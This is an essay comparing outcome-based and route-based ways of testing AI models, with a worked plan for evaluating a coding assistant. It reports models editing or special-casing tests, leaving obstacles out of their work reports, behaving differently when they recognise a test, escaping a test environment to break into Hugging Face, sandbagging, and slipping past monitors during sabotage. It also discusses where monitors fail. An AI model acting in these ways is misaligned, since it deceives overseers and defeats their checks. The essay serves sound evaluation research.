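When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored ordinary performance and stopped them from editing the tests, though they still cheated in other ways. The researchers also let models end a task by flagging it for a person, which gave them an acceptable alternative to passing. On the conflicting repair tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

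But an agent that can resubmit has more chances to get a wrong answer past a check than a model that answers once. The earlier formula for the share of accepted answers that are right used a fixed f, the share of wrong attempts that pass the check. Suppose a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing, and the agent can solve half of its tasks. If it submits one wrong program for each task it can't solve, about 95% of the accepted programs will work. If it may submit ten different wrong programs for each of those tasks, the chance that at least one passes rises to 40%, and only 71% of the accepted programs will work. This calculation assumes that wrong programs pass by luck, without the agent using feedback to look for gaps in the check. *ImpossibleBench* measured a smaller effect. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate across models on the conflicting repairs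 from 33% to 38%.

Defenders of the route view reply that no list of outcomes is ever complete. The company that wants correct bills also wants a program that its staff can maintain and that doesn't leak data, and it has many other requirements that it will think of only when something breaks one of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals in real workplaces may change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

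There is evidence that automatic checks miss a lot. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, reports that software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of their quality or because they broke the project's conventions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two lead its index of general capabilities.

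OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded without help on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Yet the lowest of METR's three time-horizon figures for an earlier model, 11.3 hours, implies success on more than half of tasks that short. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but real work seems to be harder than automatically scored work of the same length.

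METR has since broadened its tests in an update published in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which depend on judgment. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a computer could check the result.

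None of these shortfalls has to involve cheating, and people found most of them by looking at the finished work. The best defence of the outcome view is that a company doesn't have to list everything it wants in advance, because a competent person can recognise bad work when she sees it. An incomplete list therefore counts more against automatic checks than against judging by results. But a person can reject only what she notices, and a special exception for the tested bills is harder to notice than bad style because it may be one line among thousands. She will find it much sooner if she can see what the agent was doing when it wrote that line.

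The route view has a similar problem, because a list of forbidden routes is as incomplete as a list of outcomes, and cheating is easy to miss. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the programming puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs. In one repair, the task was to make a program stop relying on outdated settings, but the program could pass the altered test only by preferring one of them. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that preferred the outdated setting and explained that this kept the program compatible with older versions. The monitor accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

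For some tasks, the outcome can't be specified without saying how the agent must produce it. Someone who asks an agent to run an experiment wants a number that came from the experiment. If the agent makes up a number that happens to be right, a check of the number will find no error, even though the agent never ran the experiment. A defender of the outcome view can add "and the agent must have run the experiment" to the specification, but the tester then has to examine how the agent got the number to find out whether it met that requirement.

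Reports of finished work raise the same difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test, but OpenAI's safety document, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. A manager who reads only the report may not learn that anything went wrong.

The same document describes more signs that the model recognised when it was in a test. If a model cheats less when it recognises a test, the test itself is a cue, and the model may cheat more in real use. METR raised a related worry about the successors to GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and it would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

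## What each view implies for testing frontier models

Whether testers need to examine how a model reached a result depends on what they want the result to prove. They may want to claim that the model has a certain skill, that it will succeed at a certain rate on similar tasks, or that it will not do a particular thing, such as read files its user has put off limits. The same test can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for another.

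Benchmark designers are often vague about what their benchmarks measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, though almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% came with evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guidance advises testers to define the construct in advance and to consider whether they want to predict a real-world outcome or measure an abstract concept. This is roughly the difference between a claim about success rates and a claim about skill.

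*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) makes a similar point about logs, the records of what an agent did. People may study logs to improve a test, to predict real-world performance or to find dangerous actions, and "the target determines the burden of proof". Suppose an agent tries to open a hidden answer file, can't, and fails the task. The attempt doesn't change its success rate, but it matters a great deal for any claim that the agent respects limits.

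### Claims about skill

On the route view, saying that a model has a skill is partly a claim about how it reaches its answers. Saying that a model can do number theory, for example, means more than that it produced the right six primes. A supporter of this view would remove a convenient cue and check whether the model still succeeds, or would report a measure like derivation-adjusted accuracy, which excludes answers reached by guessing or search.

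A supporter of the outcome view would take "can do number theory" to mean succeeding on a wide range of number-theory problems, and would accept a high score on many varied new ones. The two standards would rarely lead to different conclusions if tests were far broader than they are now, because a method that solves every kind of problem in a field is hard to tell apart from skill in that field.

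Testers sometimes have to fail an agent that achieved the specified result. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, by the American standards institute NIST, describes a change to how NIST uses CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack software with known flaws. NIST now tells agents that they must exploit the flaw described in the task. An agent fails if it causes the specified damage with a generic denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms the target. This is correct if the test is meant to show that the model can exploit that flaw, but someone who only wants to know whether the model could take a server offline should count the attack as a success.

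A tester can also forbid too much. NIST used to bar agents from looking up "any additional information" about the flaw, but it dropped that rule because human researchers often download the program's source code and study it.

Whether a tool spoils a test depends on the skill being tested. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems, and its designers gave their own model a calculator because they were more interested in reasoning than arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest building this into the test by letting every model answer with an expression that the scoring program then evaluates, though the same change would ruin a test of arithmetic.

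### Claims about success rates

The outcome view is strongest when the claim is about how often a model will succeed. If a tester could draw 400 tasks at random from the work people will give a model next year, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 4 points, whatever route the model took to its answers. But nobody can sample next year's work, so the tester has to judge how closely it will resemble the tasks she has. On the route view, the model's reliance on cues helps her judge this, along with its score and its record on other tests.

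Developers' guidance on agents leans towards the outcome view. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* warns against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the booking policy. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic says it had found a better solution for the user. The airline might disagree, so a tester who grades only results still has to decide whose interests to judge them by.

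Anthropic doesn't defend the strict version of the outcome view, though. It tells testers to close loopholes and to read transcripts, the full records of what an agent wrote and did. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the code history left over from earlier attempts. That history won't be there in real use, and neither will the hidden source code that GPT-5.6 Sol found in one of METR's tasks.

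Testers who look only at a model's score, and not at how it worked, can also underestimate the model. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95%.

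Testers also need to define the success rate. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The difference matters less where users can easily check every answer and ask again.

### Which aids count as part of the model

A success rate measures a model together with its harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. Testers disagree about how much of that software to include. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026.

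With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's own context management, which kept Astra's private reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for both harnesses on the same set of unpublished games.

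| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness.

ARC Prize holds that the two harnesses measure different things, and it now reports results from both. The standard harness compares models from different companies under identical, minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it.

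OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gains from a higher score, but its argument is sound for success rates, since ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use both settings.

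The argument is less decisive for a claim about skill. The people who set the human baseline by playing the games could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move has a handicap they didn't. But deciding what to write down could be part of that skill, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

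Some aids do more of the task for the model than others. In an earlier test reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize excluded such harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who wrote the software. That objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, whose features aren't designed for any particular game.

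A third harness let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added others for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. But Astra wrote those programs itself, so someone testing whether it can master a new environment might reasonably give it the credit.

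Readers need to know which harness produced a score. Astra's 99.9% was widely shared alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

The harness also affects how much testers can learn about how a model reached its result. On the standard harness, ARC Prize could read Astra's notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so it has less evidence of how Astra got the higher score.

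ARC-AGI-3 scores depend partly on how many actions a player needs, so they measure one aspect of how a model reaches its result without anyone having to read its reasoning. At the maximum setting on the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, which makes it unlikely that Astra won by trying everything.

### Claims that a model will not do something

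No test can include all the situations covered by a claim that a model will never do some harmful thing. A supporter of the outcome view would accept good behaviour in a long run of varied tests, including tempting ones, as support for such a claim. OpenAI built a test of this kind after its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

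This is strong evidence of improvement, but a clean record doesn't rule out rare violations. If a model breaks no rules in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below about 3 / n. So 300 clean runs rule out rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and even at that rate a million tasks would produce about 100 violations.

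The calculation also assumes that the model isn't behaving better because it recognises the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning this in its reasoning.

On the route view, a tester therefore needs to know why the model behaved well. The model may have respected the limit, noticed the test or failed to see a way past the limit, and the tester would expect different behavior in new situations depending on which is true. The easiest evidence to get is the model's written reasoning, but that evidence has become weaker with Astra.

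OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect what it is doing from its reasoning. OpenAI's more technical document calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage.

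These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, but still concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

Later models may be even harder to audit. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra alarmed several safety experts. Looped Transformers pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all.

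Astra therefore looks safer than Sol under the outcome view, but there is less evidence for assessing it under the route view. A model can break fewer rules and also leave fewer traces when it breaks one. Poor monitorability doesn't directly undermine the 0%, which measures what Astra did, not what it wrote. But poor monitorability makes it harder to tell why Astra stayed within its limits, and so whether it would do the same elsewhere.

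A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well, and a model that can underperform on purpose without being detected may not have been trying.

### Choices in designing a test

The two views lead to different decisions about the details of a test, though they overlap more than the dispute might suggest.

| Choice | Outcome view | Route view |
|---|---|---|
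| Tools and web search | Whatever users will have | Only what leaves the tested skill to the model |
| Answer options | Shown only if users will supply them | Withheld, or shown in a separate test to see what they give away |
| Altered items | Changes that users are likely to bring | Changes that break a suspected cue without making the item harder |
| Hidden test sets | Yes, because users' problems will be new | Yes, along with altered items, because hidden items can share a cue |
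| Audits of reasoning | To find loopholes and faulty graders | To find out how the model got its answers, and what it tried when it failed |
| What to report | Success rate, margin of error, cost and harness | The same, with the loss under each alteration and any broken rules |

Testers have the most trouble with web search. The Network counts searching for benchmark answers online as one way a model can score well "without genuinely solving the task". NIST runs its coding tests entirely offline, but in cybersecurity tests it lets agents install software and visit approved sites. It accepts that for some tasks, full internet access may be the most realistic way to test what a model can do.

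Supporters of both views can agree to block published answers, but are more likely to disagree about manuals or worked examples. If engineers will let the model consult manuals, a supporter of the outcome view has no reason to exclude them from the test, but someone testing whether the model understands a programming language might do so.

Hidden test sets are the least controversial choice. ARC Prize does not publish its official games and bars the companies whose models it tests from retaining the games. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started an evaluation program that uses test data the models have not seen.

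Audits take a lot of work, because an agent's transcript can be very long and cheating may be too rare for spot checks to catch. NIST uses several AI models to review each transcript, and found them more reliable when it gave them the intended solution. Reviewing transcripts this way could easily penalise an agent for solving a task in an original way. While developing its system, NIST found it useful to have the models flag any success that differed from the expected solution, but people then checked the flagged cases and refined the instructions to remove false alarms.

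### Two plans for one coding assistant

Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to fix bugs in its software and can do 400 test runs. One bug, adapted from an example in Anthropic's guidance, is a login page that accepts a blank password.

A tester who holds the outcome view takes 400 recent faults from the company's private records and deletes any later versions of the code that contain the repairs. She gives the assistant the web access, tools and memory settings that the engineers will use. She grades each repair with automatic tests that the assistant can't see, and engineers inspect a sample of the finished code. She reports the success rate, the cost and the share of repairs the engineers would accept. After the company starts using the assistant, she tracks how many of its repairs the engineers have to undo.

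If the assistant succeeds 80% of the time, the tester's margin of error is about 4 points. But suppose that in 60% of the old records, an engineer had already found the cause and added the name of the faulty file. The assistant repairs 90% of those faults and 65% of the others, which gives the 80%. New reports come from customers, who don't know which file is faulty, so its success rate in use will be 65%. The tester could have avoided this error by using reports as customers wrote them, but she would have had to notice that engineers had added to the old records.

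She could also pass a bad repair. The assistant might make the login page reject an empty password and a missing one, the two cases in Anthropic's example, without fixing the underlying fault. If the program strips spaces before it checks a password, someone who types a single space might still get in. Her hidden tests will catch this only if someone thought to include that case.

A tester who holds the route view starts by stating the skill, which is finding the cause of a fault in unfamiliar code and repairing it. She uses 100 faults in four versions each:

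- the original
- one with file names removed from the report
- one with the files and variables renamed
- one in which a visible test contradicts the written instructions, to see whether the assistant reports the conflict or cheats

Engineers check that the second and third versions of the task are still reasonable. The assistant works offline. AI reviewers read every transcript, and people check what the reviewers flag, including attempts to open forbidden files in failed runs. The evaluator reports every broken rule and the success rate on each version.

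This plan would reveal the assistant's dependence on file names, because a drop of 15 points across 100 pairs is too large to attribute to chance. But because she tests only a quarter as many faults, her estimate of the ordinary success rate has a margin of error of about 8 points instead of 4, and she is more likely to miss a rare kind of fault. She may also underestimate how well the assistant will do when it can consult manuals, because she keeps it offline. She will miss any cue she didn't think to alter and any trick the assistant leaves out of its written reasoning.

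Her reviewers may reject good work too. Anthropic's example includes an optional check that the agent used a particular tool to read the login code. An agent that saw the same code through a search tool would fail that check, even if its repair was sound.

The company also wants to promise that the assistant will never copy customer records. If the first tester sees no copying in 400 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 375 incidents in 50,000 tasks. The second tester could leave fake records within reach and see whether the assistant tries to open them, but the assistant might recognise the trap. Neither test can support the promise, so the company would do better to deny the assistant access to the records.
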